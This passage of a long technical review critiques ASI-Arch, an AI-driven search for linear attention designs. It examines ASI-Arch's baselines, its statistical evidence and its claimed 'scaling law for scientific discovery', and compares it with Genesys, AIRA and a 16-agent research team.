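A calculation with loss also suggests that DeltaNet might well match the finalists if it had equal training time. Heineman and colleagues describe a standard formula in which part of a network's loss, B/Dᵝ, depends on the number of training tokens D. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 (B = 411 and β = 0.28), DeltaNet's loss would fall by 0.03 to 0.06 with the extra text. At 340 million parameters, the finalists' perplexities on Wikipedia text correspond to a loss 0.02 to 0.04 below DeltaNet's.

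For anyone who runs a finished model, prompt speed matters more than training time. Someone willing to accept half of DeltaNet's speed could instead use a DeltaNet with about twice as many parameters. The same formula (with A = 406 and α = 0.34) predicts that doubling the size of a network with 1.3 billion parameters lowers its loss by about 0.07. The larger network would take longer to train than a finalist, but it would be a strong baseline, and the published comparison doesn't include one.

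A slower design can still be worthwhile if it learns more from each token, because high-quality text is sometimes scarce. The 0.97 points measure this kind of efficiency rather than savings in computing time or memory, which are the usual reason for choosing linear attention.

### Parameter counts and simpler additions

Liu and colleagues don't list the finalists' parameter counts. The added components have their own parameters, so "1.3 billion" is the size of the standard configuration, and the size of each network may differ.

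An 18% increase in parameters is the low end of the apparent range for most of ASI-Arch's proposals. By the DeepMind formula, it would lower the loss by about 0.03, which is also the finalists' average lead on Wikipedia text. If the finalists were even 18% larger, size alone could explain most of their advantage in predicting text after training on 15 billion tokens.

A router's parameters may be less useful than the formula assumes. A fair test would widen DeltaNet to match the finalist's parameter count. The developers could also have reported the counts, which one line of code can compute.

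A comparison with a simpler addition would be just as informative. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, small convolutions over four neighbouring tokens, at several points in various networks. They require little computation. In his synthetic tasks, each designed to measure one ability, they raised GLA from one step of reasoning to four and helped it outperform Mamba2. In ordinary training at 1.3 billion parameters, GLA with Canon layers roughly matched Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet. He suggests that many recent refinements of linear models may largely reproduce this mixing of neighbouring tokens.

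The finalists add convolutions too, along with much more complicated routing. DeltaNet already has short convolutions, so it might benefit less from Canon layers than GLA did. Gated DeltaNet, which also has them, benefited least of the linear models in Allen-Zhu's experiments. But if DeltaNet with Canon layers scored as well as the finalists, there would be little reason to use the slower designs.

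### What the tests leave out

None of the 14 tests measures whether a network can find a fact far back in a long text. The networks trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the evaluation limited inputs to 4,096. Most of the questions are much shorter. LAMBADA requires the network to use a whole passage, but its passages are only a few sentences long, which a fixed-size memory can easily hold.

This is a serious omission because Gated DeltaNet trailed an ordinary transformer by 6.4 points in the recall tests by Yang and colleagues. Allen-Zhu also found that linear models lag behind transformers on tasks that depend on retrieval, even with Canon layers. He attributes this to errors that build up as the network compresses and retrieves information, rather than to limited memory, since his models had far more memory than the tasks required.

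Good recall tests are also hard to design. In one popular kind, a model has to find one item hidden in irrelevant text. Allen-Zhu considers this too easy, since linear models appear accurate on it but fail at simple retrieval from short texts. In his experiments, no model of this size, not even a transformer, could combine two facts, such as that one person was born in 1970 and another was born in the same year.

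The finalists might do better or worse than DeltaNet at recall. Their convolutions could handle nearby words and leave more of the memory free for distant facts, or their routers, trained on short sequences, could learn to rely on the convolutions and underuse the memory. The average scores don't show which is true. For a company that wants to process long documents cheaply, closing even a quarter of the 6.4-point gap would be worth more than a gain of 0.97 points on short questions.

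## What drives the search, and do more experiments bring more discoveries?

ASI-Arch records a lesson after every experiment so that later designs can improve on earlier ones. If the lessons help, results should get better over the course of the search. In 2025, Liu and colleagues went further and announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery", under which more computing time reliably brings more breakthroughs. The evidence that the system learns is weaker than this claim suggests, because a search that learned nothing would have produced several of the curves they report.

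### The course of the run

Fitness, the score that combines loss, benchmarks and a language model's grade, rose quickly over about the first 400 experiments and slowed near experiment 900. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the sigmoid in the fitness formula, which makes each further gain add less to the score. The underlying losses and benchmark scores kept improving.

This explanation works only if the gains enter the formula in large units, such as 1 for a 1% gain. In small units (0.01 for the same gain), the sigmoid would be almost a straight line over the permitted range and would not slow anything down. Later runs of the system rule out small units, because their best designs scored up to 2.55 across the three terms. In small units, a design with the top grade and 10% gains on both loss and benchmarks would score only 2.05.

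If a 1% gain does count as 1, the measurements soon make little difference to a design's score. The average successful design has a small-scale loss 3.7% below DeltaNet's, which already gives it 0.98 out of a possible 1 for loss. Reducing the loss further can add only 0.02, but a rating one grade higher from the judge adds 0.11. The choice of parents late in the search would then depend mostly on the judge's opinion. Xu and colleagues describe a similar shift, from exploration driven by benchmarks to "broader subjective refinement", and say they intended the formula to produce it.

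The first 200 experiments, half of the period of fast growth, couldn't build on each other because the candidate pool was fixed. The simplest explanation for any rise during that time is that the best design found so far tends to improve as more designs are tried.

Of the high-performing designs from the second half of the search, 78% had parents among the first 900. This is not far above the 70% expected if ASI-Arch had picked parents at random from all earlier designs. With random picks, the chance of getting a parent from the first 900 would have fallen from 100% at experiment 901 to 51% at the last experiment, averaging 70% over the second half. Xu and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that the formula worked as intended, since the sigmoid gives all high-scoring designs a similar chance of becoming parents.

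ASI-Arch picks parents from its ten fittest designs. If it had kept finding fitter ones, they would have pushed the old designs out of the top ten, and the share of old parents should have dropped well below 70%. The 78% share suggests that some early designs stayed near the top for a long time, so many later successes were variations on old parents. To tell whether the old parents were especially productive, one would also need to know their share among the later designs that failed.

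### The comparison with OpenEvolve

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. It works on any program that a computer can score. For the 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and allowed each 120 attempts. They trained the resulting designs at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens.

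| | ASI-Arch | OpenEvolve | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that gave a usable design | 37.4% | 8.3% | – |
| Lowest loss | 4.1043 | 4.3454 | 4.3861 |
| Highest average on eight benchmarks | 35.00 | 34.05 | 32.05 |

ASI-Arch differs most clearly from a general system in the share of its designs that are usable. It has a code checker and a repair loop made for this task, which evidently help. Architecture code has to satisfy many conditions at once, and a general system without such help mostly fails to do so.

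The other two rows compare the best of about 45 designs with the best of 10. (Exactly 45 out of 120 would be 37.5%, so the number of attempts must have differed from 120.) Even if both systems produced designs of the same average quality, the best design would probably come from the larger group. For normally distributed results, the best of 45 averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 averages 1.5.

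Having more designs could explain much of ASI-Arch's benchmark lead over OpenEvolve. Among the designs published from the original search, small-scale scores have a standard deviation of about one point on seven tests, or 0.9 on eight if LAMBADA stays near zero. With that spread, the larger group would lead by about 0.6 points on average, and the actual lead is 0.95. Having more designs explains little of the lead in loss. The published designs differ by only about 0.05 in loss, which would give the larger group a lead of 0.03, but ASI-Arch leads by 0.24, so its designs were probably also better at predicting text. A fairer test would have let OpenEvolve continue until it also had 45 designs, which would have taken about 540 attempts at its success rate.

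Each attempt also uses more tokens in ASI-Arch, because its checks, repairs, analyses and summaries all use the language model. Comparing systems by the tokens they use, as *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) recommends, would account for this. Training uses more compute than the language model does in this task, so counting tokens might not change the conclusion, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many tokens each system used.

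The DeltaNet column shows a loss of 4.3861, compared with 4.5749 at this size in the original 2025 search, with the same number of parameters and training tokens. Something else in the training must have changed, perhaps the learning rate or the software. The change lowered DeltaNet's loss by 0.19, slightly more than the 0.17 by which the average successful design beat DeltaNet in the original search. By this measure, the retrained DeltaNet would have ranked among the 105 discoveries. Losses from the two sets of experiments are therefore not comparable, and some of the original gains may have depended on a training recipe that suited DeltaNet badly.

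The new run did well even relative to its own baseline. Its lowest loss is 6.4% below DeltaNet's, while the lowest among the published designs from the original 1,773 experiments is 5.9% below. The altered training may explain this, or the original search may have produced lower losses in designs that later failed. A newer language model may also need only a hundred attempts to match what the models of early 2025 achieved in many hundreds.

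### Two reruns and a different library

Liu and colleagues also reran the whole search twice with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping each run at 120 results. They dropped the 200-experiment cold start and updated the pool after every 20 results. A third run used the same settings but took its literature from GPT-5.5 with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The developers asked it to find and summarize relevant papers, then converted its report into the format of the original notes.

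The scores are totals of the three fitness terms. On this scale, DeltaNet gets 1.44 and the maximum is 3.

| | First rerun | Second rerun | AI-gathered literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score after 20 results | 2.3518 | not reported | 2.3526 |
| Best score after 60 results | 2.3518 | not reported | 2.4510 |
| Best score after 100 results | 2.3518 | not reported | 2.5500 |
| Best score after 120 results | 2.5161 | 2.4311 | 2.5500 |

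The run with AI-gathered literature finished 0.034 ahead of the first rerun. This is well within ordinary variation, since the two reruns had identical settings and finished 0.085 apart. The lead looks stronger when measured by the area under the best-score curve, which rewards early progress. By that measure, the run with AI-gathered literature led the first rerun by 4.3, while the two reruns differed by 1.3. Still, there are too few runs to establish an advantage by either measure. Liu and colleagues conclude only that AI-gathered literature can support the system without extensive work by people, which is reasonable. It would save people from having to choose about 100 papers.

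The reruns are weaker evidence that the system learns. The first rerun found a design scoring 2.3518 within 20 results and nothing better in the next 80. If the pool's first update came after 20 results, none of the first 20 designs built on another. Those 20 results account for 85% of the total rise from DeltaNet's score, although the sigmoid exaggerates the later slowdown.

Independent attempts would produce much the same pattern. If a program with no memory drew 100 designs from an unchanging source, each would be equally likely to be the best, so the best would be among the first 20 one time in five. A long plateau like the one in the first rerun would therefore not be unusual. Between the 20th and the 120th draw, such a program would set 1.8 new records on average. The first rerun set at least one, and the run with AI-gathered literature set at least two.

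The reruns show that the system reliably finds a fairly good design early on, but they don't show that it improves from there. Liu and colleagues consider the reruns evidence that the trend wasn't an accident of a single run, and point out that the areas under the two curves differ by only 0.45%. However, those areas are 281.3 and 280.1, and a run that reached 2.3518 immediately and never improved would have an area of about 280 to 282.

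### Which parts of the system matter?

Liu and colleagues never removed a part of the system to see whether its search for linear attention designs got worse. They replaced the literature notes but didn't run the search without any. They also didn't test what the Analyzer, the judge, the novelty check and the rule for choosing parents contribute on this task. They trace about half of the designs' components to papers and most of the rest to earlier experiments, based on which sources the designs resemble, but that doesn't show what the system would have produced without those sources.

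Xu and colleagues did run such tests for ASI-Evolve, the more general system, on the puzzle of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Several AI systems have reached about 2.636. Xu and colleagues compared the full system with a version without the Analyzer and one without literature notes, running each three times.

Without the literature, the search started slowly but eventually jumped to higher scores and kept improving. Without the Analyzer, it started well but soon reached a long plateau, though some runs still got to about 2.636. The literature therefore seems to help most at the beginning and the Analyzer later on, which fits their intended roles.

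It is hard to know how much of this applies to linear attention. The puzzle has an exact score that takes little compute, so when the Analyzer explains why one arrangement beat another, the difference is real. A benchmark result for a network with 20 million parameters depends partly on chance. Xu and colleagues expect the Analyzer to matter more on complex tasks, which give it more information to interpret. But it might matter less, or even do harm, if it draws confident lessons from random differences.

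The rule for choosing parents made a large difference on the puzzle. One rule, UCB1, favours high scores but adds a bonus for designs the system has rarely tried. With GPT-5-mini, it reached a result of 2.63597 in 17 steps. MAP-Elites, which preserves different kinds of solutions, took 79 steps to reach the same result. Choosing at random worked well at first and then fell behind both. The comparison did not include ASI-Arch's own rule, a random draw from the ten best designs.

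A different team, Liu and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara, Penn State and LinkedIn, ran a test closer to ASI-Arch's task. Their system has 16 AI researchers, each with a background in a different scientific field and private notes on its past work. The AI researchers searched for linear attention designs, with a fixed limit of 80 proposals. The score combined language modelling, common-sense questions and retrieval, with the human-designed starting point set at zero. The best design scored 1.04 with the full system, 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds, 0.56 without the private notes, and 0.76 when all researchers got equal turns instead of the successful ones getting more.

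These differences look large, but they come from one run per version and compare only the best design from each. A lucky design in the full version would have made every other version look worse. All versions also kept the shared record of earlier proposals and results, so we can't tell from them how a team without any shared memory would do.

The most important missing comparison is between the search loop and the same number of model calls spent on independent proposals. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), a paper on discovering equations with language models, observes that most work on AI discovery omits this comparison. It matters because a capable model already makes good guesses at the first attempt, and picking the best of many good guesses can look like progress.

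*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) gives an example of such controls in architecture search. An AI agent ran about 100 experiments in sequence and kept each change that lowered the validation loss. In one control, a program chose 100 architectures at random from a fixed range of options. In a second, the agent could adjust the training settings but not the architecture. The second control would be especially useful for ASI-Arch, because a change in training alone seems to have improved DeltaNet as much as the average discovery did.

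### A scaling law for discovery?

The claim of a scaling law is based on a graph in the 2025 version of the paper. It plots the number of state-of-the-art designs found so far against the computing hours used, and the points lie close to a straight line. Liu and colleagues concluded that computing power can replace human effort as the limit on research progress.

A constant success rate also produces a straight line. The search had 105 successes in 1,773 experiments, or 5.9%. If every experiment had that same chance of success, the expected total would be about 26 after a quarter of the experiments, 53 after half, 79 after three quarters and 105 at the end. The graph would be close to a straight line even if earlier results did nothing to improve later experiments.

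If ASI-Arch learned from its experiments, its success rate should have risen and the line should have curved upwards. At a constant rate, about 12 of the 105 successes would come from the first 200 experiments, when the system had no experience to use. A line straight from the start would mean that the system succeeded no more often with experience than without it. That would be disappointing for a paper that presents its system as a blueprint for self-accelerating AI.

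The graph can't rule out learning either. If the success rate had risen steadily from 4% at the start to 8% at the end, the search would have had about 44 of its 105 successes by the halfway point, compared with 52 or 53 at a constant rate. Chance alone typically moves that number by about five, so a doubling of the success rate would be easy to miss.

The count also depends on which designs the developers chose to retrain. They retrained only some of the designs that had beaten DeltaNet at the small size, and only retrained designs could count as state of the art. If they chose similar numbers from each part of the search, that would also make the line fairly straight.

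Progress in a field depends on the best design available, which even a perfectly reliable line would not measure. The line counts successes, and each success had to beat the same two models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, throughout the search. A hundredth design that barely beats them counts as much as the first, even if it is a close variation of the ninety-ninth. The best design improves much more slowly than the count grows. The table shows what to expect from a search that doesn't learn, if the quality of its designs follows a normal distribution.

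| Experiments | Designs that pass the fixed standard | Best design, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 592 | 3.9 |

When a search goes from 1,000 to 10,000 experiments, the number of "discoveries" grows tenfold, but the best design improves by only 0.6 standard deviations. Someone who looked only at the number of discoveries would expect ten times the computing power to bring ten times the progress.

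Other researchers have been more cautious about such laws. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found that growth levels off in programs that discover equations by fixed rules, and contrasts this with ASI-Arch's straight line. Its fitted numbers didn't carry over from one setting to another, so the paper recommends reporting any such law with the setting it came from. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) studied how to divide a limited number of proposals and explicitly declines to call its result a universal law.

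The 2026 version of the ASI-Arch paper makes a smaller claim, that the system kept finding state-of-the-art designs throughout the 1,773 experiments, with "no saturation in sight". This describes the count fairly. But a system that meets a fixed standard 6% of the time will keep meeting it until it runs out of different designs, and the novelty check is lenient enough to delay that for a long time.

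Evidence for a scaling law would require several searches with different budgets, for instance three each with 100, 200, 400 and 800 experiments. The developers would retrain the best design from each search at a larger size, with new random starting values, and evaluate it on tests the search hadn't used. They would then fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the outcome of a 1,600-experiment search before running it. A parallel set of independent proposals would show how much of the improvement came from learning. At 5.6 GPU hours per experiment, the twelve smaller searches alone would take about 25,000 GPU hours, more than the original project.

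A test using the existing records would take less compute. The developers could randomly pick 50 designs from the first 200 experiments and 50 from the last 200, then retrain all 100 at 340 million parameters on a billion tokens. This would take about 2,500 GPU hours, an eighth of what the project used. Clearly lower losses for the later designs would show that ASI-Arch improved with experience, but not which part of the system was responsible.

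### Has anyone else repeated the result?

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published results from rerunning the search or retraining the 105 designs, although the code for both has been public since 2025. The two known reruns come from the system's developers, who used a different language model and different pool settings, stopped after 120 results, and reported only fitness scores. These reruns show that the process works with another model, but they don't test whether a new search would again produce about a hundred designs that beat the baselines at 340 million parameters, or one that gains about a point at 1.3 billion.

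Later work has also not adopted the designs as baselines. The Santa Barbara team cites ASI-Arch as an earlier example of automated design but compares its own result with Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, all designed by people.

A university group could run part of the check. Five short training runs each of DeltaNet, FusionGatedFIRNet and a DeltaNet widened to match FusionGatedFIRNet's parameter count would take about 375 GPU hours at 340 million parameters.

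## How does it compare with other attempts to let AI design architectures?

People automated the design of neural networks long before language models could write code, though early results for language often proved weaker than they first looked. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to describe others, rewarding it according to how accurate the networks it described were after training. For image recognition, the search tried 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. For language, it produced a new recurrent cell, the part of an older type of network that updates a memory after each word. The cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection of newspaper text, 3.6 lower than the previous best.

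That lead disappeared in 2017, when Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned the training settings of several designs with equal care and the LSTM, a human design from 1997, beat the newer cells. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as a leading search algorithm on the same newspaper text.

Later searches started from the transformer. Google's Evolved Transformer (2019) translated better than the original at every size tested, but its advantage was largest in the smallest models. Google's Primer (2021) came from a search over short programs. At 500 million parameters, it matched the baseline transformer's quality with about a quarter of the training compute. One of its two main changes was a short convolution after the queries, keys and values, where DeltaNet also has one.

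Since about 2023, language models have increasingly taken over the job of proposing changes, but the old questions about tuning and luck still apply.

### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presented a similar system, Genesys, a month before ASI-Arch appeared. Genesys can redesign the whole repeating block of a language model, including ordinary attention, while ASI-Arch can change only a linear attention layer.

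Genesys stores each block as a tree of code units. Every unit takes and returns data in the same form, so the system can replace one without rewriting the others. About three quarters of new designs change part of one parent, a fifth combine units from two parents, and the rest start from scratch. The search began with five human-made designs, including a GPT-style transformer and Mamba2.

The tree also makes it easier to write working code. Suppose a block has six units and a language model gets each one right half the time. Writing all six at once takes 2⁶ = 64 attempts on average. Writing one unit at a time, and keeping each one that passes its tests, takes 6 × 2 = 12 shorter attempts. In a test with 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92%, against about 6% for a single direct prompt. The full procedure cost about $15 per proposal, or roughly $16 per valid design, while the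 direct prompt cost $0.30 per proposal, or roughly $5 per valid design. But direct prompts often produced trivial networks, with about a quarter as much code.

Genesys tests designs on what its developers call a ladder of scales. It trains about 1,000 designs with 14 million parameters, then fewer at each larger size, ending with five at 350 million. The steps overlap in time, so results from larger networks help decide which designs become parents. ASI-Arch chose parents using only results from its smallest networks.

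The search produced 1,162 designs, of which 1,062 completed training and testing. The language models cost an average of $28.63 per design, or about $33,000 in total. Training ran on eight machines with eight graphics processors each.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a control that ASI-Arch lacks. Over the first 300 designs, the average accuracy of recent designs rose by 4.1 points, but it rose by only 0.01 when every proposal had to start from one of the five human designs, with no access to earlier AI designs. It rose by 2.2 points when test results didn't guide the choice of parents, and by 3.4 without the research literature. These appear to be single runs, but the gap between 4.1 and 0.01 is good evidence that this kind of search can build on its own results.

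In Genesys, a language model rates each proposal before any code is written, and its ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the finished designs. Genesys had already rejected the lowest-rated proposals, which weakens the correlation. ASI-Arch's judge may do better because it also uses test results.

The final designs did little more than match the human ones. At 350 million parameters, after 50 billion training tokens, the best AI design averaged 61.81 on nine tests, compared with 61.78 for the GPT-style transformer. At 125 million parameters, the best AI design averaged 58.39 and Mamba2 averaged 58.37. One of the nine tests has only 71 questions, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.16 points, about five times the AI design's lead at 350 million parameters.

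According to the abstract, the AI designs beat the human ones on six of nine tests. For each test, this count compares the best score among five AI designs with the best among five human designs, and all five AI designs had at least one win. If all ten designs were equally good, the AI group would win six or more tests about a quarter of the time. On average, the five AI designs scored 0.6 points below the five human ones at 350 million parameters and 0.25 points above them at 125 million.

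### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits architecture design between AIRA-Compose, which arranges known building blocks, and AIRA-Design, which writes new ones.

Arranging blocks is a large problem in itself. A stack of 16 layers, each of which can be attention, a feed-forward layer or Mamba, has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible arrangements. These blocks all have fast, tested code already, so there is little risk that a layer will be slow or leak information from later tokens. However, the agents can't add new operations to the list. ASI-Arch could write new operations, but it couldn't rearrange the layers.

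In AIRA-Compose, 11 AI agents had 24 hours to test arrangements in networks with only millions of parameters. Pepe and colleagues then scaled the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This gave 14 architectures, some made of transformer parts alone (AIRAformers) and some that also use Mamba layers (AIRAhybrids). At 1 billion parameters, AIRAformer-D was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2, and AIRAhybrid-D was 3.8% more accurate. The comparison must be with Llama's architecture retrained under similar conditions, because Meta trained its released model on far more data than an academic comparison could use.

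Across the full range of sizes, the reported gains are in how fast the models improve with scale. AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than the best transformer from Composer, an earlier search method. AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed hybrid, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid. A faster rate means that a design gains more from each increase in scale, not that the model is better by the same percentage. This would be valuable for large models if it continued, but a rate estimated from networks of up to 3 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

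AIRA-Design gave 20 agents the harder job of writing new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs, the agents' designs came within 2.3% of the best human result at matching documents and within 2.6% at classifying text. On Autoresearch, a benchmark for improving a small model's training script, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reached a prediction error of 0.968 bits per byte of text, lower than the best published result. Autoresearch gives every attempt the same training time, so a slower design trains on less text.

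The agents beat one human baseline by rearranging known parts but fell slightly short of another when they invented new parts. This fits ASI-Arch's tendency to use familiar components. But the baselines were very different, since Llama 3.2 is a fairly plain transformer, while the best results on Long Range Arena come from designs made for long inputs.

### Human designs since ASI-Arch's baselines

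People have meanwhile kept changing the memory itself. Gated DeltaNet has one number for how fast the whole memory fades and one, the writing strength b, for both erasing and writing. Kimi Delta Attention (2025) lets each column of the memory fade at its own rate. Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) keeps this and also separates erasing from writing:

Sₜ = S̄ + (w ⊙ vₜ − S̄(b ⊙ kₜ))kₜᵀ

S̄ is the old memory after fading, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The erase gate b now has one number per entry of the key, and the write gate w has one per entry of the value. Suppose the memory holds 3 under a key and the new value is 5. With a single writing strength, the result always lies between 3 and 5. With an erase gate of 1 and a write gate of 0.2, the layer removes the 3 and stores 0.2 × 5 = 1. The layer can therefore clear outdated content without storing much in its place.

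Mamba-3, the successor to Mamba2, comes from work on state-space models. It uses the previous token's input as well as the current one when it updates its stored state. That state can rotate as well as fade, which helps with tasks like tracking whether a count is odd or even. Mamba-3 also does more computation for each number it fetches from the processor's memory, using capacity that would otherwise sit idle during text generation.

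Xu and colleagues did not compare their finalists with any of these designs, even in the 2026 rewrite.

### A team of 16 AI researchers

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues in Santa Barbara published a search that started from Gated DeltaNet-2. It used 16 AI researchers, all copies of GPT-6 Astra. To stop the identical models from all having the same ideas, the team gave them different scientific backgrounds, in the form of guides of about 2,000 words to fields such as Bayesian filtering or computer caches.

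One researcher at a time proposes a change, with its equations, a way to compute it in parallel and a result that would count against it. One reviewer checks the mathematics and the computing resources needed, and another checks whether the idea is new and worth testing. A separate agent writes the code. After the test, the researcher records what it learned in its private notes and shares the general lessons. The next turn usually goes to a researcher whose recent proposals improved on the team's best design, but researchers who have had few turns get a bonus to keep them involved.

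Of the 80 proposals, 63 led to a trained and tested network. Each network had about 150 million parameters, and those as computationally demanding as Gated DeltaNet-2 trained on 13.5 billion tokens. This training took roughly a hundred times the compute ASI-Arch used for each of its small networks. Liu and colleagues tested far fewer ideas than ASI-Arch did, but the larger training runs made each result much more informative.

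They also compared designs more fairly, by giving each the same amount of training computation. Gated DeltaNet-2 needs 11% more computation per token than Gated DeltaNet, so it trained on 13.5 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. The winning design needed another 0.01%, so it trained for one step fewer out of 6,453. Because equal computation can still take longer if the code is slow, they also limited each design to 1.2 times Gated DeltaNet-2's time per training step. ASI-Arch's five finalists would all have exceeded a similar limit relative to DeltaNet, because even the fastest takes 1.21 times as long per token.

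### Context-First DeltaNet

The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2's matrix. The matrix alone always returns zero for a query of zero, like a straight line that has to pass through the origin. The second memory, a vector m, acts like the line's intercept and adds the same amount to the answer for every query. The matrix then needs to store only what differs from one query to another.

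Both memories learn from the same error. Without some scaling factors and a learned shift of the keys and queries, the update is:

1. Compute the joint error: δ = w ⊙ vₜ − S̄(b ⊙ kₜ) − cβm
2. Correct the vector: add cδ to m
3. Compute the remaining error: δ′ = (1 − c²β)δ
4. Correct the matrix: Sₜ = S̄ + δ′kₜᵀ

Here c is a learned weight for the vector and β is the average of the erase gate. Suppose the two memories' joint prediction is 10 too low, with c = 0.3 and β = 1. The vector goes up by 3. Its contribution to the prediction is also weighted by 0.3, so the prediction rises by 0.9, and the matrix corrects the remaining 9.1. In the actual layer, c starts at about 0.09, so the vector initially corrects less than 1% of each error. But the vector never fades, so errors that keep pointing in the same direction add up in it. Steps 2 and 4 combine into a single update that fits the usual method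 of processing text in chunks.

Four researchers contributed to the design. The linear attention specialist added the vector, building on a human design called Parallax. Another researcher introduced the learned shift, and one with a background in adaptive filtering corrected the scaling. The next version updated the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but worsened results on common sense and retrieval. A fourth researcher, whose field was predictive representations, reversed the order.

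Unlike most of ASI-Arch's finalists, this design changes the central memory rule. But GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than o3 or GPT-4.1, so the difference may have little to do with how the team works.

Liu and colleagues then trained the design and three human ones at 1.3 billion parameters with equal computation:

| | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
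|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, billions | 100.0 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia text | 16.27 | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA | 12.04 | 11.66 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common sense, eight tests | 53.73 | 53.90 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding an item hidden in a long text | 54.99 | 59.11 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieving facts from real documents | 33.17 | 32.47 | 32.52 | 33.41 |

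Context-First DeltaNet is best in every row, which is a stronger result than any single number in the table. Its leads over the best human design in each row are only 0.63 points on common sense, 0.43 on hidden items and 0.24 on real documents, and each design had just one training run. BoolQ accounts for 0.81 points of its 1.88-point lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 on common sense, and Gated DeltaNet-2 does worse on BoolQ than a program that always answers "yes".

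The hidden-item average covers 14 combinations of task and text length. Context-First DeltaNet beats Gated DeltaNet-2 in six of them, loses in six and ties in two. At about 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, it does worse on both tasks tested.

### What the search score rewarded

Context-First DeltaNet scored 1.04 on the team's combined measure of text prediction, common sense and retrieval. The measure's weights, estimated from the published results for four designs, imply that retrieval supplied about three quarters of that score.

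The retrieval test used in the search was easier than the final one. In the search, the network received the first token of the answer and had to predict each remaining token, given the correct ones before it. In the final test, it had to write the whole answer. The small Context-First DeltaNet could evidently continue an answer but rarely start one, since on the simplest task at about 4,000 tokens it scored 98.4% in the search and 1.0% in the final test. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 25.0% and 19.2%.

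This task accounts for about 60% of the retrieval gain during the search, so without it the design would have scored roughly 0.57 instead of 1.04. The weakness disappears at 1.3 billion parameters, where the design gets 99.6% on the same task at the same length. The team may therefore have found a good design partly because its search score was too high.

The comparisons with other versions of the team (no scientific backgrounds, no private notes, or equal turns) use the same score, so the overrated task alone could explain much of the full team's lead. Liu and colleagues note that the full team found its best design at iteration 68, while the team without backgrounds made no progress after iteration 22. But the full team's new designs beat their parents less often, in 9 of 41 cases (22%), compared with 12 of 42 (29%) without backgrounds and 15 of 46 (33%) with equal turns. This may be because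 better parents are harder to beat. Still, these numbers are weak evidence that the backgrounds or the adaptive turns helped.

A further experiment changed the search goal to text prediction alone. The best small design then had a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.4 against 52.3), but it scored 3.0 points lower on retrieving hidden items and 1.0 lower on common sense. BoolQ accounts for most of the common-sense gap. The retrieval gap matters more for ASI-Arch because its search score included no useful measure of retrieval from long texts.

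### An indirect comparison

Liu and colleagues did not test any ASI-Arch designs, but Gated DeltaNet appears in both teams' papers at 1.3 billion parameters, which allows an indirect comparison. The table shows each design's difference from Gated DeltaNet in its own paper, using six common-sense tests that both papers include and leaving out BoolQ:

| Design | Accuracy, in points | Perplexity, Wikipedia text |
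|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's five finalists, average | +0.7 | −3.9% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | +0.6 | −1.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | −0.3 | −1.4% |
| Context-First DeltaNet | +0.8 | −3.3% |

By this measure, ASI-Arch's designs are about level with the best of the newer ones. But their test was easier, because they trained on as many tokens as Gated DeltaNet despite being slower, while Gated DeltaNet-2 and Context-First DeltaNet trained on 13% fewer. The differences in accuracy are also small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison leaves out retrieval, where Gated DeltaNet-2 made its largest gains.

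The two versions of Gated DeltaNet also raise a question about how much training Xu and colleagues used. They report 15 billion training tokens for their version, while the Santa Barbara team used 100 billion, yet the two score almost the same on HellaSwag (57.55 and 57.47) and WinoGrande (58.01 and 57.46). Their perplexities on Wikipedia text are 16.84 and 16.27, a gap of only 3.5%. By the DeepMind formula, the network with less training should have a perplexity at least 25% higher. Different training recipes could explain some of this, but the scores fit better with the 100 billion tokens that Xu and colleagues give for the same experiment in *ASI-Evolve*.

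### The systems side by side

The gains in the next table can't be used to rank the systems, because they depend heavily on the baseline. Genesys's best design beats the strongest of the five human-designed architectures it was compared with by 0.03 points and the weakest by 2.10. DeltaNet was already an old baseline when ASI-Arch started, while Gated DeltaNet-2 was among the newest available to the Santa Barbara team. The tests also differ, and AIRA's gains are percentages that may not be percentage points. The numbers of trials are just as hard to compare, because one trial could involve a network with 14 million parameters or one with 150 million.

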